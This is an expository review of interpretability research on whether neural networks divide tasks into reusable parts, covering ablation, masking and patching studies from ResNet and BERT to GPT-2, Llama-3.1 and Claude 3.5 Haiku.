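In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) looked for reusable parts within a single task. They call a network structurally compositional if it breaks a task into subroutines and carries out each one in a subnetwork that an experimenter can ablate separately. Despite the name, this is a form of functional modularity, because the definition doesn't depend on how the connections are grouped.

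In one task, the network sees four images, each containing two shapes. In three of them, one shape is inside the other and touches it. The network must pick the image that breaks this rule. Correct answers alone don't show whether it checks "inside" and "touching" separately or has learned a single template for the combination.

Lepori and colleagues trained a mask to isolate a subnetwork that picks the odd image by "inside" alone, ignoring "touching". They then tested the subnetwork on sets where the odd image broke only the "inside" condition and on sets where it broke only the "touching" condition. A subnetwork for "inside" should do better on the first kind, and the rest of the network should do better on the second kind once that subnetwork is removed. If the network instead used a single template, neither test would show a difference.

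The experiments used two image-recognition networks, ResNet50 and Wide ResNet50, with three combinations of "inside", "touching" and the number of shapes. They also used BERT-Small, a four-layer language model, on tasks in which a verb must agree with its subject, or a pronoun such as "himself" with the noun it refers to. In these language tasks, each subroutine determined whether one of the two words is singular or plural.

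The subnetwork did significantly better on its own subroutine in all 16 combinations of network, task and subroutine, but after ablation the difference was statistically significant in only eight. In ResNet50, the difference after ablation was significant for both subroutines when the task combined "inside" with number, but for neither when it combined "inside" with "touching". When the task combined number with "touching", the difference was significant only for "touching".

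Lepori and colleagues interpret this last case as a small module for "touching" and a more diffuse implementation of number, but their counts don't fit that description well. In the three networks, the subnetworks for "touching" kept about 42%, 4% and 31% of the connections that could be masked, while those for number kept about 1%, 9% and 1%. Removing even a small subnetwork can evidently affect the other subroutine.

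The objection from untrained networks is stronger here than for Csordás and colleagues, because the original network never had to pick images by "inside" alone. Training the mask on this new task might therefore create a solution that the network did not already contain. Lepori and colleagues repeated the procedure on untrained networks and again found subnetworks that computed one subroutine and not the other, so the 16 positive results from the subnetwork test are weak evidence by themselves.

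Ablation was more informative. Removing the subnetwork from an untrained ResNet50 reduced accuracy to chance on everything, and removing it from an untrained BERT-Small often produced the opposite of the expected pattern. All the ResNet50 and BERT-Small results differed significantly from those of untrained networks, except the three ResNet50 cases that had failed to separate.

The comparison still favours the trained networks somewhat. Lepori and colleagues tried many settings for each trained network, including which layers to mask, and kept those that gave the clearest separation after ablation. They then applied the same settings to the untrained networks. A separate search might have found more separation in the untrained networks.

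### The effect of pretraining

Lepori and colleagues also compared pretrained networks with networks trained from scratch. In BERT-Small, pretraining on text made the subroutines separate more reliably after ablation and often made the subnetworks much smaller. For verb number in singular sentences, the subnetworks kept 17,000 to 65,000 of the maskable connections in pretrained networks, compared with 0.95 to 3.4 million in networks trained from scratch.

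One explanation is that a model trained on text already has a way to detect singular and plural words and only has to use it for the new task. Pretraining gave no clear benefit in ResNet50, but that model had only learned to match altered versions of images from the experiment itself, while BERT-Small had learned from general text. The difference may come from the breadth of the pretraining rather than from language.

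### Circuits for ten string-editing operations

The experiments so far compared two operations at a time. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025), in *Circuit Compositions*, trained one transformer with about 58 million weights on ten operations that edit strings of symbols, including combinations of those operations. Six of them edit a single string. For the string A B C D, they give:

- copy: A B C D
- echo: A B C D D
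- repeat: A B C D A B C D
- reverse: D C B A
- swap: D B C A
- shift: B C D A

The other four join two strings or delete one of them.

Mondorf and colleagues masked activity instead of connections. Each mask keeps some of the individual values that the attention and MLP blocks produce and replaces the others with their average for the task. They trained each mask to reproduce the full model's predictions, rather than the right answers, while keeping as few values as possible. The circuits kept from 13% of the values for copy to 39% for prepend, which joins two strings in reverse order.

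Most pairs of circuits had a Jaccard index between 0.2 and 0.3. The highest value was 0.46, for the two operations that join strings, followed by 0.42 for reverse and swap and 0.39 for echo and copy. Two random circuits the same size as the reverse and swap circuits would have an index of about 0.09.

Overlap between two circuits was a poor predictor of whether one could do the other's task. The repeat circuit contained 42% of the copy circuit and copied strings with 90% accuracy. The reverse circuit contained 57% of the copy circuit but never copied a string correctly. The copy circuit could not repeat a string, even though the repeat circuit could copy one.

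Mondorf and colleagues measured cross-task faithfulness, or how closely a circuit's predictions matched the full model's on another task, with 1 as a perfect match. The copy circuit scored 0.64 on swap, but this overstates the sharing because swap changes only the first and last symbols, so copying gets most of the positions right. At the positions where the correct answers differ, the score was 0.01.

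The method recovered every active neuron in tests on small transformers compiled from written programs, where the correct circuit was known. It also produced identical masks for prepend in five training runs from different random starting points.

However, the circuits changed when Mondorf and colleagues set the discarded values to zero instead of their average. The two versions of the copy circuit had a Jaccard index of only 0.19, lower than the 0.37 between the original copy and swap circuits. The echo circuit's accuracy at copying fell from 83% to 1%, although it still performed its own task with 76% accuracy. The finding that the echo circuit can also copy therefore depends on what replaces the discarded values.

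### Combining two circuits

If circuits are reusable parts, combining two of them might produce a circuit for a third task. Mondorf and colleagues tested this by keeping every value that belonged to either circuit. The table shows the percentage of strings that each single or combined circuit edited correctly.

| Circuit | Copy | Echo | Repeat | Reverse | Swap | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
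| Copy | 99 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 16 | 1 |
| Echo | 83 | 93 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| Repeat | 90 | 6 | 86 | 12 | 21 | 1 |
| Reverse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 96 | 1 | 0 |
| Swap | 65 | 0 | 0 | 27 | 94 | 7 |
| Shift | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 95 |
| Repeat + reverse | 80 | 78 | 69 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Swap + reverse | 57 | 2 | 0 | 45 | 60 | 33 |
| Swap + repeat | 89 | 13 | 0 | 56 | 84 | 31 |
| Shift + echo | 94 | 46 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 56 |
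| Reverse + echo | 54 | 6 | 0 | 80 | 27 | 15 |

The clearest success was the combination of the repeat and reverse circuits, which performed echo with 78% accuracy, although neither circuit could do so alone. Swap and reverse together reached 33% on shift. But combined circuits also lost abilities that their parts had. Accuracy at reversing fell from 96% with the reverse circuit alone to 10% when it was combined with the repeat circuit, and swap and repeat together could not repeat a string at all.

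The procedure may cause some of these losses. It has to hold the values outside both circuits at some average, and Mondorf and colleagues used the average for the first circuit's task. In all five combinations, the second circuit's task lost more accuracy than the first's. Combining the same circuits in the opposite order would show how much of the loss comes from this choice.

The gains are also hard to interpret. The full model already performs echo almost perfectly, so adding back more of its activity might restore that ability even if the added values were unrelated to reversing. Adding an equally large random set of values to the repeat circuit would test this. If accuracy on echo stayed near 6%, the gain would have to come from something specific to the reverse circuit.

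## Two-task perception networks and networks built in modules

Masks and ablations reveal divisions that arise during training. Experimenters can also build divisions into a network before training, either by choosing which layers two tasks share or by wiring the network as two modules, and then measure how well the network performs and what each part does.

### Splitting a network for words and music

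*A Task-Optimized Neural Network Replicates Human Auditory Behavior, Predicts Brain Responses* (Kell, Yamins and colleagues, 2018) describes a network trained on two sound tasks. One was to identify which of 587 words occurred in the middle of a two-second speech clip. The other was to identify which of 41 genres a two-second music clip belonged to. Background noise, such as a recording of a city street, made both tasks harder.

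Kell and colleagues first tried nearly 200 architectures on each task separately, and the same twelve-layer design did best on both. They then built branched versions of it, in which the tasks shared the layers before the branch point and each had its own copy of the layers after it. Only seven of the twelve layers had trainable weights. Five were convolutional, meaning that they apply the same small filters across the whole input, and two were fully connected. This gave seven possible branch points, and the team trained a network for each one.

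Two completely separate pathways performed better than a network that split only at the final classification layers. Networks that shared a few early layers did almost exactly as well as the separate pathways. Kell and colleagues chose the network that shared the most layers without a statistically significant drop in performance. It has seven shared layers, ending with the third convolutional layer, and then two branches of five layers each.

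Sharing the later layers may have hurt performance partly because it made the network smaller. The fully separate version had nearly twice as many parameters as the fully shared one, which had to do both tasks with half as many late units. A fairer comparison would keep the total size constant, as in *Computational Advantages of Pathway Specialization for Object Recognition and Visually-guided Grasping*, which uses single-pathway and dual-pathway networks of matched capacity. The chosen branch point also depends on the statistical test. With more test sounds, a smaller drop in performance would become significant, and the same rule might have put the branch earlier.

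### Faces and objects in one network

In *Why Are Face and Object Processing Segregated in the Human Brain?*, Dobs, Kell and colleagues (2019) applied the same search to vision. The human brain has a region that responds selectively to faces but apparently none for cars or spiders, and they wanted to know whether recognising faces requires separate processing. They trained VGG16, a standard image-recognition architecture, to identify 1,000 people, to sort objects into 600 categories, or to do both, with 300,000 training images for each task.

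They first checked whether the two tasks require different features. They trained a classifier on activity in the second-to-last layer of each single-task network to tell apart ten people or ten kinds of object that the network had not been trained on. Guessing would give 10% accuracy.

| Network trained on | Accuracy on new faces | Accuracy on new objects |
|---|---|---|
| Faces only | 100% | 50% |
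| Objects only | 65% | 88% |

A network that shared all its layers performed almost as well as the networks trained on a single task, even though each of those networks had features much better suited to its own task. The shared network identified 93.99% of faces correctly, compared with 94.60% for the network trained only on faces. On objects, it scored 55.37%, compared with 57.22% for the network trained only on objects. The losses became statistically significant only when the branch came after the last of the five pooling layers (layers that condense the output of the filters), and they never reached two percentage points.

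Dobs and colleagues saw two possible explanations, which accuracy alone can't distinguish. The network might recognise both faces and objects from a common set of features, or it might have divided into separate parts during training, even though its design had no branches.

*Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks* (Dobs, Martinez and colleagues, 2022) used ablation to test whether a network trained on both face and object recognition relied on the same filters for both tasks. The filters had largely divided between the tasks. Ablating one population impaired face recognition more than object recognition, and ablating another did the reverse, which is a graded double dissociation. The division was especially pronounced in the last convolutional layer.

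The small loss in performance from sharing every layer is therefore not evidence that the two tasks use the same units. A shared layer with enough filters can contain a specialised group for each task, in which case splitting the layer into branches improves performance little. Similarly, the branching search in the network of Kell and colleagues shows that the word and music tasks can share seven layers without a measurable loss in performance, but ablations are needed to show whether the tasks depend on the same filters in those layers.

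Dobs and colleagues repeated the experiment with other visual categories to check whether faces were a special case. The networks also separated these categories from general object recognition, though to varying degrees. This somewhat weakens the parallel with the brain, because a tendency to separate many kinds of visual task can't by itself explain why the brain has a region for faces but apparently none for cars.

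The design also favours separation in a way that the earlier experiments with adding and multiplying did not. The network has to name faces and categorise objects such as chairs, so it can identify the task from the image. The images and answers both differ between the tasks, and Csordás and colleagues had found that networks share less when inputs and outputs differ, even if the operation is identical. The face and object experiment varies the inputs, the outputs and the required features together, so it can't show which of them produced the split.

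### Other pairs of perceptual tasks

Training one network on two tasks reduces performance more for some pairs of tasks than for others. Avcu, Hwang and colleagues (2023), in *A tale of two lexica*, trained recurrent networks on spoken words. One network learned to map a word's sound to its articulation, another to its meaning, and a third to both. The two mappings group words differently. "Cat" and "cast" differ by one speech sound but are unrelated in meaning, while "cat" and "cats" are close in both sound and meaning.

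As with faces and objects, features learned for one task, mapping spoken words to articulation or to meaning, worked poorly for the other. But the network trained on both word tasks did worse than the one trained on faces and objects, and failed to find the features needed for an efficient mapping, possibly because both tasks used the same words. A network can send images of faces and objects through different filters, but it has to map each spoken word to both its articulation and its meaning. The networks also differed in size and architecture, so this explanation is only a guess.

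Networks can learn to recognise both identity and emotional expression from the same picture of a face. *Challenging the Classical View* reports that networks trained to recognise expressions to near-human accuracy also come to represent identity, and that networks trained on identity also come to represent expression. In untrained networks, accuracy on these tasks did not rise from layer to layer, so the effect isn't simply a product of the architecture. *Emergence of Interpretable Functional Specialization in Neural Networks* (2023) describes specialisation in networks trained on both tasks. The two findings are compatible, because a network trained on one task can carry information that is useful for another, and a network that learns both can still develop parts that matter more for one of them.

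Tasks can interact even when a network has separate groups of units for them. People often see faces in objects such as cars or electrical sockets, which psychologists call face pareidolia. Gupta and Dobs (*Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, 2025) trained networks on different combinations of identifying faces, detecting faces, categorising objects and detecting objects, and compared them with human behaviour and brain recordings. They found human-like pareidolia in networks optimised for both faces and objects. This suggests that learning about objects can change how a network treats things that look like faces. Measuring accuracy losses on the two original tasks would not show this effect.

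### Building the modules first

The face and object network developed specialised parts without any structural modules. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, asked whether each module will specialise in one task if a network is wired as two modules from the start.

The network receives pictures of two handwritten digits. If the digits have the same parity (both odd or both even), it has to report one of them, and otherwise the other. In the basic version, each module receives one picture. A module can recognise its own digit without help and needs only the parity of the other digit. With an ideal division of labour, each module would therefore need to send the other only a single bit.

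Each module is a recurrent network of n units, all connected to each other. A fraction p of the n² possible connections runs from each module to the other. To measure structural modularity, Béna and Goodman use Q, the proportion of connections that lie inside modules minus the proportion expected if the connections were placed at random while each unit kept the same number of them. In this network, the two modules contain 2n² internal connections and there are 2pn² between them. The internal proportion is 1/(1 + p), and the expected proportion is one half, so

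Q = 1/(1 + p) − 1/2 = (1 − p) / 2(1 + p)

Q is 0 when every possible connection between the modules exists, and approaches its maximum of 0.5 as p approaches zero. The main experiment used modules of 25 units, so there were 625 possible connections in each direction. With 63 connections in each direction, p is about 0.1 and Q is about 0.41, and with only one, Q is 0.498.

### Three measures of specialisation

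Béna and Goodman measured how strongly each module is linked to each digit in three ways.

- In probing, they freeze the trained network and train a separate classifier to identify one digit from the activity of one module. High accuracy means that the module carries information about that digit.
- In ablation, they train a common readout to identify the digits from both modules, then switch off one module and measure the loss in accuracy for each digit.
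- In the correlation measure, they keep one digit fixed while varying the other. If a module's activity stays similar, it is linked mainly to the fixed digit.

Each measure M has a base value b that indicates no link, such as the 10% accuracy expected from guessing a digit. They rescale it to run from 0 to 1:

M̄ = (M − b) / (1 − b)

A module's specialisation is its rescaled score for the first digit minus its score for the second. The specialisation of the whole network is half the difference between the two modules:

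F = |F₀ − F₁| / 2

Suppose a probe of the first module identifies the first digit with 91% accuracy and the second with 28%. The rescaled scores are 0.9 and 0.2, so F₀ is 0.7. If the second module shows the opposite pattern, F₁ is −0.7 and F is 0.7. F is 0 if both modules encode both digits equally well, or if both encode the same digit better by the same amount.

These measures show where information is present, but not where the network computes it. A module might carry the other module's digit only because it received the answer through the connections between them. Even the ablation measure uses a newly trained readout, so it doesn't test how much the original parity task depends on each module. Béna and Goodman had noticed another problem with probing in their 2021 experiments. A retrained readout of a module's full activity could identify digits very well even if the module's recurrent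 weights were random. They therefore placed a bottleneck of five units between each module and its output, enough to carry the identity of a digit but little else about the picture.

### When the modules specialise

All three measures gave a similar result. Specialisation was weak even when Q was above 0.4, which researchers would usually call highly modular, and rose sharply only as Q approached 0.5. In the 2021 version, which had modules of 100 units, Béna and Goodman found that two of the three measures did not begin to rise until Q exceeded 0.49, when fewer than 1% of the possible connections between the modules remained. The third, based on weight masks, rose more gradually but did not increase much until Q was about 0.4.

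One hundred connections between two modules of 100 units look sparse on a wiring diagram, but they can carry far more than one bit. A diagram with two clear clusters is therefore weak evidence that the clusters have different functions.

Béna and Goodman then varied the data, the resources and the architecture. Specialisation depended on all three, and the factors interacted.

| Change | Effect on specialisation | Suggested reason |
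|---|---|---|
| The two digits are often the same | Lower | Knowing one digit already gives away much about the other |
| The modules receive letters from two separate sets | Higher | Learning to recognise one set helps less with the other |
| Fewer connections between modules | Higher, especially with separate inputs | Less information leaks from one module to the other |
| Fewer units in each module | Higher, especially with common inputs | One module no longer has room to recognise both digits |
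| Both modules receive both pictures | Lower | Neither module depends on the other for its information |
| A narrow bottleneck before the output | Higher | The modules have to do work that the output layer could otherwise do |
| Separate outputs that compete to give the answer | Lower | One module often makes all the decisions and so needs both digits |

The measures can miss specialisation in the last case. If one module makes every decision and the other supplies it with information, the two have different jobs, but F can still be low. Béna and Goodman acknowledge that this is a form of specialisation, and they note that none of their measures would detect a specialised group of units spread across both modules. The clusters that Yang and colleagues found in undivided recurrent networks were also defined by what the units did rather than by built-in wiring.

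As the number of connections between modules increased, accuracy on the task rose and specialisation fell. Extra connections also mean extra adjustable weights, so the gain doesn't show that mixing the tasks was itself an advantage. But gradient descent did not favour keeping the modules separate when using both lowered the error.

### Changes within a single trial

The network ran for several time steps on each pair of pictures, and Béna and Goodman measured specialisation at every step. In these tests, each module received its own picture, and both modules fed a common output.

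When the pictures stayed the same and the modules had many connections, specialisation dropped as soon as the modules began to communicate and then stayed level. All the information was available from the start, so further exchange added little. When random noise changed the pictures at each step, every step added some new information, and specialisation kept falling.

In another test, the digits emerged from noise at different times. When only one digit was visible, both modules came to represent it. When the second appeared, each module shifted towards its own digit, and then specialisation declined again. These shifts were faster with 100 connections between modules than with one.

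The weights stay fixed during a trial, so these changes don't involve learning. The same module can look specialised at the second time step and unspecialised at the fifth. A single specialisation score for a recurrent network therefore depends on when the experimenter measures it, much as the fixed points in the cognitive-task networks depended on the period of the trial.

### Scarce resources can increase both specialisation and sharing

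Béna and Goodman remark that when computational resources are abundant, a network has no incentive to share or reuse them. Driscoll and colleagues, however, found that tasks still shared motifs in networks almost ten times the usual size. This finding goes against the remark, but the two studies measured different quantities, so their measurements don't conflict.

F compares the information in two halves of a network, which the experimenter defined in advance. Driscoll and colleagues tested whether two tasks use the same fixed points, regardless of where in the network the units that produce them are. F would be 0 if a ring attractor extended over both modules and served two tasks, which would count as complete sharing. It would also be 0 if each module held a full copy of everything. A low F is therefore consistent with either sharing or duplication, and the experiments with built-in modules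 don't directly test whether large networks stop reusing their parts.

The parity task also needs both digits at once, whereas Driscoll and colleagues' networks did one task per trial, which makes it easier for tasks to share circuits.

Csordás and colleagues' results seem to create a second conflict, since networks that were too small shared more connections between tasks, while small modules specialised more. A made-up example shows how a shortage of units can cause both effects. Suppose recognising a digit takes 20 units, and two modules both receive both pictures. If each module has 40 units, it can recognise both digits, and F can be 0. If each has only 25, it can recognise only one digit, so the modules have to divide the digits between them and F rises.

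Suppose an undivided network recognises a digit under one cue and a letter under another, and each task again takes 20 units. The tasks can be entirely separate if the network has 40 units, but if it has 25, at least 15 must serve both. A shortage of units therefore makes the tasks share units in this network, whereas in the first network it removes duplicate recognisers.

Researchers could train two-module recurrent networks on MemoryPro and MemoryAnti, varying the number of units and the number of connections between the modules. Interpolating between the cues would show whether the tasks use the same ring attractor at each setting, and ablating each module would show whether that ring depends on one module or both.

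## Related tasks in language models that use the same circuit

Researchers have to guess which of a language model's tasks share a step, and then test the guess. The first detailed success came from GPT-2, a 2019 model. More recent studies of models from 2024 have found more direct evidence of reuse.

### Two tasks that end by copying a word

Merullo and colleagues compared two tasks in GPT-2 Medium. In indirect object identification, the model has to finish a sentence with the right name. For example, after a statement that Matthew and Robert had fun at school, it should complete "Robert gave a ring to" with "Matthew". In Colored Objects, the model is given one solved example, then a list containing a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and has to answer "What color is the pencil?" Both tasks require the model to choose a word from earlier in the prompt and copy it, although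 the prompts look very different.

At each position in the text, an attention head assigns weights to the positions up to that point and brings in information from them in proportion to the weights. One head can change another's weights by changing the signal that sets them.

Wang and colleagues traced a circuit for the name task in GPT-2 Small in 2022 using path patching. This is a form of activation patching in which the inserted activity can reach only chosen later parts of the network. Merullo and colleagues applied the method to both tasks in the larger model. They first found the heads with the largest direct effect on the output, then the heads that influence those, and so on back through the network. Both circuits had three steps.

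| Step | Name task | Colour task |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a repeated word | At the second "Robert", duplicate-token and induction heads pick up the earlier mention | At the second "pencil", mostly the same heads pick up the earlier mention |
| Steer attention | Three inhibition heads steer the mover heads away from "Robert" | Three content-gatherer heads steer the mover heads towards the pencil's colour |
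| Copy the answer | Mover heads attend to "Matthew" and raise its score, while a negative mover head attends to "Robert" and lowers its score | Mostly the same mover heads attend to "blue" and raise its score, and the negative mover head has little effect |

The main difference is in the second step. A repeated name marks the wrong answer, but a repeated object leads to the right one.

To check the role of the content gatherers, Merullo and colleagues stopped them from attending to the question. Accuracy fell from about 50% to 35%, roughly what the model would get by guessing among the three listed colours. The same intervention on randomly chosen heads from the same layers left accuracy at about 50%.

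### How the overlap is counted

The two circuits have 25 heads in common. The name circuit also has the three inhibition heads and the negative mover head, and the colour circuit has the three content gatherers, which makes 32 heads in all. Merullo and colleagues describe their 78% figure only as the proportion of shared nodes, but it matches the Jaccard index for these counts, 25/32. The shared heads are a larger proportion of each circuit taken separately, at 25 of 29 heads for the name task and 25 of 28 for the colour task. The circuits would share about two heads by chance.

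The count depends on the cutoff Merullo and colleagues chose. They kept the most important 2% of heads at each stage, the smallest share that included every head they had identified in either circuit. They patched only attention heads, so the count doesn't cover MLP blocks.

For contrast, they traced a circuit for the greater-than task, in which a model completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a plausible end year. Four of the circuit's 18 components also belong to the colour circuit and three to the name circuit, which they report as overlaps of 22% and 17%. These percentages are not directly comparable with 78% because they are shares of the greater-than circuit alone, and half of that circuit's components are MLP blocks, which the other two circuits could not include. For heads alone, the Jaccard index between the greater-than and colour circuits is 4/33, or 0.12,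 still far below the 0.78 for the two copying tasks.

A fourth task, completing prompts such as "The capital of France is", uses seven attention heads, four of which are mover heads that also belong to both copying circuits. The early MLP blocks build up information about France, and the mover heads extract the capital from it. Since "Paris" never appears in the prompt, the mover heads do somewhat more than copy visible words.

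### Repairing the colour task

GPT-2 Medium gets only 49.6% of the Colored Objects questions right. It always answers with one of the three colours in the final question, so its mistakes come from choosing the wrong one. The inhibition heads, which prevent this kind of mistake in the name task, are active in the colour task too, but they spread their attention over all three colours and the answer to the solved example. The negative mover head mostly attends to the first token of the prompt and does little.

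Merullo and colleagues made the three inhibition heads and the negative mover head split their attention equally between the two wrong colours. If the circuit works the same way in both tasks, the inhibition heads should then steer the mover heads away from those colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, with no new mistakes. Adjusting only the inhibition heads raised it to 81.5%, and adjusting only the negative mover head raised it to 78.1%.

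The gain in accuracy is not very surprising by itself, because the experimenters had to know the right answer to decide where the heads should attend, and a head that lowers the score of two wrong answers will help whether or not it belongs to a shared circuit. The mover heads, further along the network, provide better evidence. After the experimenters adjusted the inhibition heads, the mover heads attended 8.7% less to the wrong colours on average, and their direct contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. Merullo and colleagues measured these effects only on questions the model had answered correctly before the adjustment, so the changes do not simply reflect its new correct answers.

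The overlap alone could not rule out that the heads do unrelated jobs in the two tasks, as in the pooled layout. But from the name circuit, we can predict that changing three heads in a particular way will alter a specific group of later heads in a specific direction. This prediction held in a task with very different prompts, which would be an unlikely coincidence if the heads did unrelated jobs.

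The study therefore shows that the mover heads, which copy the answer, are used in both tasks and do the same job in each. It also shows that the inhibition heads' connection to the mover heads works under both kinds of prompt, although it does nothing useful for the colour task in the unmodified model. Merullo and colleagues speculate that the information about which object the question concerns arrives too late for the inhibition heads to use. This is plausible because the content gatherers and the inhibition heads sit in neighbouring or even the same layers.

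The overlap was smaller in larger versions of GPT-2. Of the ten heads with the largest direct effect on each task, the two tasks shared five in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Five of the name task's top ten heads in GPT-2 XL still behaved like mover or negative mover heads in the colour task, although other heads had larger direct effects there. A larger model may have several sets of heads that can perform the same function and use different sets in different tasks. The fixed cutoff might also explain part of the decline, because ten heads are a smaller share of a larger model.

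### Changing the prompt without changing the task

In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested whether the original 26-head name circuit in GPT-2 Small still works when the wording of its task changes. In their first variant, John and Mary go to the store, and "Mary was happy" comes before "John gave a drink to". Both names occur twice, so a circuit that works by ruling out the repeated name should fail. The full model still ranks "Mary" above "John" about 89% of the time.

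With everything else in the model ablated, the original circuit outperformed the full model. Its margin between the right and wrong names was 1.29 times the full model's when the prompt mentioned "Mary" twice, and 2.59 times when it mentioned her three times. The ablation caused this by removing every path through which the extra mentions of "Mary" could reach the heads that detect repeats, so "John" was the only repeated name those heads could detect. An isolated circuit's high score on a new prompt can therefore be misleading, even when the circuit does well on the prompts used to find it.

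Nainani and colleagues then searched for a new circuit for each variant. Both circuits contained all 26 original heads and all 110 original connections. The circuit for two mentions of Mary had ten additional connections, and the circuit for three mentions had twenty, giving connection overlaps of 92% and 85%. These circuits reproduced about 77% of the full model's margin. In both, the same inhibition heads receive signals from both names, and these signals have opposing effects. The model does better when Mary comes first, so an earlier head that usually attends to the first name seems to influence which signal prevails.

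This is strong evidence that the variants share parts, but the evidence that each part keeps the same function is weaker. Most heads' attention changed by less than 0.05 in the isolated circuit, but the ablation had distorted that circuit. In the full model, the attention of several heads changed more, especially that of the mover heads.

Reuse can also fail within a single task. Li and colleagues found that a head's importance for one ordering of two repeated symbols did not reliably predict its importance for another. They chose heads in Pythia-410M using one ordering, then tested them on others. With eight heads in each set, the match between the normal effect and the effect of patching ranged from −0.84 to 0.89, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than leaving the heads alone. Rewording the final cue mattered much less, with matches between 0.70 and 0.96.

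### Sequences of numbers, number words and months

The sequences "1, 2, 3", "one, two, three" and "January, February, March" use different tokens but follow the same order. In *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, Lan, Torr and Barez (2023) looked for a circuit in GPT-2 Small that all three share. Their prompts placed each sequence among other words. For example, a prompt might list people born in February, March and April, then name another person and stop after "born in". They removed components one at a time and kept in the circuit those whose removal reduced performance below 80% of its original level.

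Four attention heads were important for all three kinds of sequence. The table shows how much removing each head from a task's circuit reduced performance. Performance is the model's score for the next item minus its score for the last item shown.

| Head (layer.number) | Numerals | Number words | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 44% | 79% | 52% |
| 4.4 | 33% | 34% | 73% |
| 7.11 | 42% | 45% | 45% |
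| 9.1 | 35% | 28% | 43% |

Lan and colleagues worked out what some of these heads do by looking at where they attend. When a prompt contained months in order and numerals out of order, head 4.4 attended from one month to another but not from one numeral to another, so it seems to respond to items that follow in sequence. Head 7.11 carries information about the sequence to the end of the prompt. From there, head 9.1 attends to the most recent item and raises the score of the next item in the sequence. The MLP block of layer 9 seems to do most of the computation that finds the next item. Removing that block reduced performance by more than 90% in every task, and the right answer usually became the model's top prediction only after that block.

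The removals show that the three tasks share these parts. The attention patterns suggest that the parts also do the same job in each task, but they don't test this directly. An experimenter could test it by inserting activity from "one, two, three" into a prompt about months and checking whether the model predicts "April".

Llama-2-7B, a larger model, has heads with similar roles. Lan and colleagues ablated the heads they had found for each kind of sequence and tested the model on arithmetic. It failed on 92 to 100% of two-digit additions and subtractions, compared with 20 to 33% after random ablations. This suggests that arithmetic depends on some of the same heads, but the full circuits had 80 to 100 components, and almost any task may need some of them. Ablating the same heads during an unrelated task would show how much of the damage is specific to numbers.

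### One adder for sums, months and hours

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) used patching between tasks in Llama-3.1-8B to compare ordinary sums with questions such as "What month is six months after August?" and similar questions about weekdays and 24-hour times. The model represents months in a circle when it reads them, so it might answer by moving six steps around that circle. It could also treat August as 8, add 6 to get 14, and convert 14 to February.

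These two methods should give different results under patching. On a twelve-month circle, 2 and 14 are the same point, but if the model computes an ordinary sum first, they should still be different halfway through the computation.

Feucht and colleagues first found where the model combines the two inputs. For each task separately, they used training to find a small subspace that carries a chosen quantity. Copying the subspace's contents from another prompt changes the answer to match the copied quantity. In all four tasks, the MLP block of layer 18 combined the inputs at the last token of the prompt.

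They then patched activity from one task into another. When they copied activity from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". For months, this worked about as often as the unmodified model answered correctly, and for each of the three calendar and clock tasks it worked at least 40% of the time. In the other direction, activity from "six months after August" made the model complete an unrelated sum with 14. Prompts whose sums were 3 and 15 produced different numbers, though both correspond to March. The model gave the expected total in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were too large by exactly 100.

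The model answered some questions about months wrongly because it added correctly but then failed to convert the sum into a month. For example, it failed to name the month twenty months after October, but patching often recovered the correct intermediate sum, 30. The correct sum appeared in 63% of patches across the month questions that the model answered wrongly.

The sum itself is spread over several repeating codes. For a period T, the model represents a total n by two values:

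sin(2πn/T) and cos(2πn/T)

Periodic codes give the total's position on a circle that repeats every T numbers. With a period of 10, the totals 4 and 14 share a position, but with a period of 20 they are on opposite sides. Feucht and colleagues found codes with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which suit ordinary decimal numbers. They trained linear readouts for these codes on sums alone, then used them to steer the answers to questions about months, weekdays and hours. The steering worked, but they had to make the inserted signal ten times as strong as the original, so the codes may not control the answer by themselves.

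Most of this information is written by 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the block. Ablating them reduced accuracy on sums from 95% to 24%, while ablating all the other neurons in the block reduced it only to 86%. The same selection rule picked 16 neurons for months and 15 for weekdays, all among the 28, and 26 for hours, 25 of which were among the 28.

This is the strongest evidence here that the tasks share components and that those components serve the same function in each task. The tasks depend on shared neurons, and a total computed in one task works as a total in another. Feucht and colleagues learned each task's subspace separately and did not fit a translation between tasks, so a flexible translation can't explain why the totals transfer.

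The neurons compute a sum in all of these tasks, but they handle their inputs differently. Each neuron multiplies two internal signals. In the calendar and clock tasks, about 17 of the 28 neurons take one input through each signal, for example the month through the first and the number of months through the second. In ordinary sums, both signals respond to both numbers. The term "single adder" describes the circuit's combined result. According to *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), the circuit consists of several parallel computations, each ambiguous by itself, which identify the answer only together.

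The study covers one model and only questions that count forwards from a given month. It doesn't test whether the same neurons would compute the month four months before July, or the number of months between July and September.

### Addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic found a similar case in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from October 2024. They trained a set of 30 million features to replace the model's MLP neurons. A feature is a learned unit that is active only occasionally and often corresponds to a recognisable concept. The researchers traced how the features affect one another on a given prompt, then tested the result by changing the corresponding activity in the original model.

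To compute 36 + 59, the model estimates the size of the answer and separately works out its last digit. One feature in the last-digit pathway responds when a number ending in 6 is added to one ending in 9, and promotes answers that end in 5. It is also active in texts that contain no explicit sum, such as a table of astronomical measurements in which a period begins at minute 6 and the earlier periods lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the next entry should be about 45.

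Lindsey and colleagues tested a different example, a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so a volume's year is 1959 plus its number, which gives 1995 for volume 36. When they replaced the feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. This is evidence that the same feature contributes the last digit of the sum in both ordinary arithmetic and this journal reference. For the astronomical table, the only evidence of sharing is that the feature is active.

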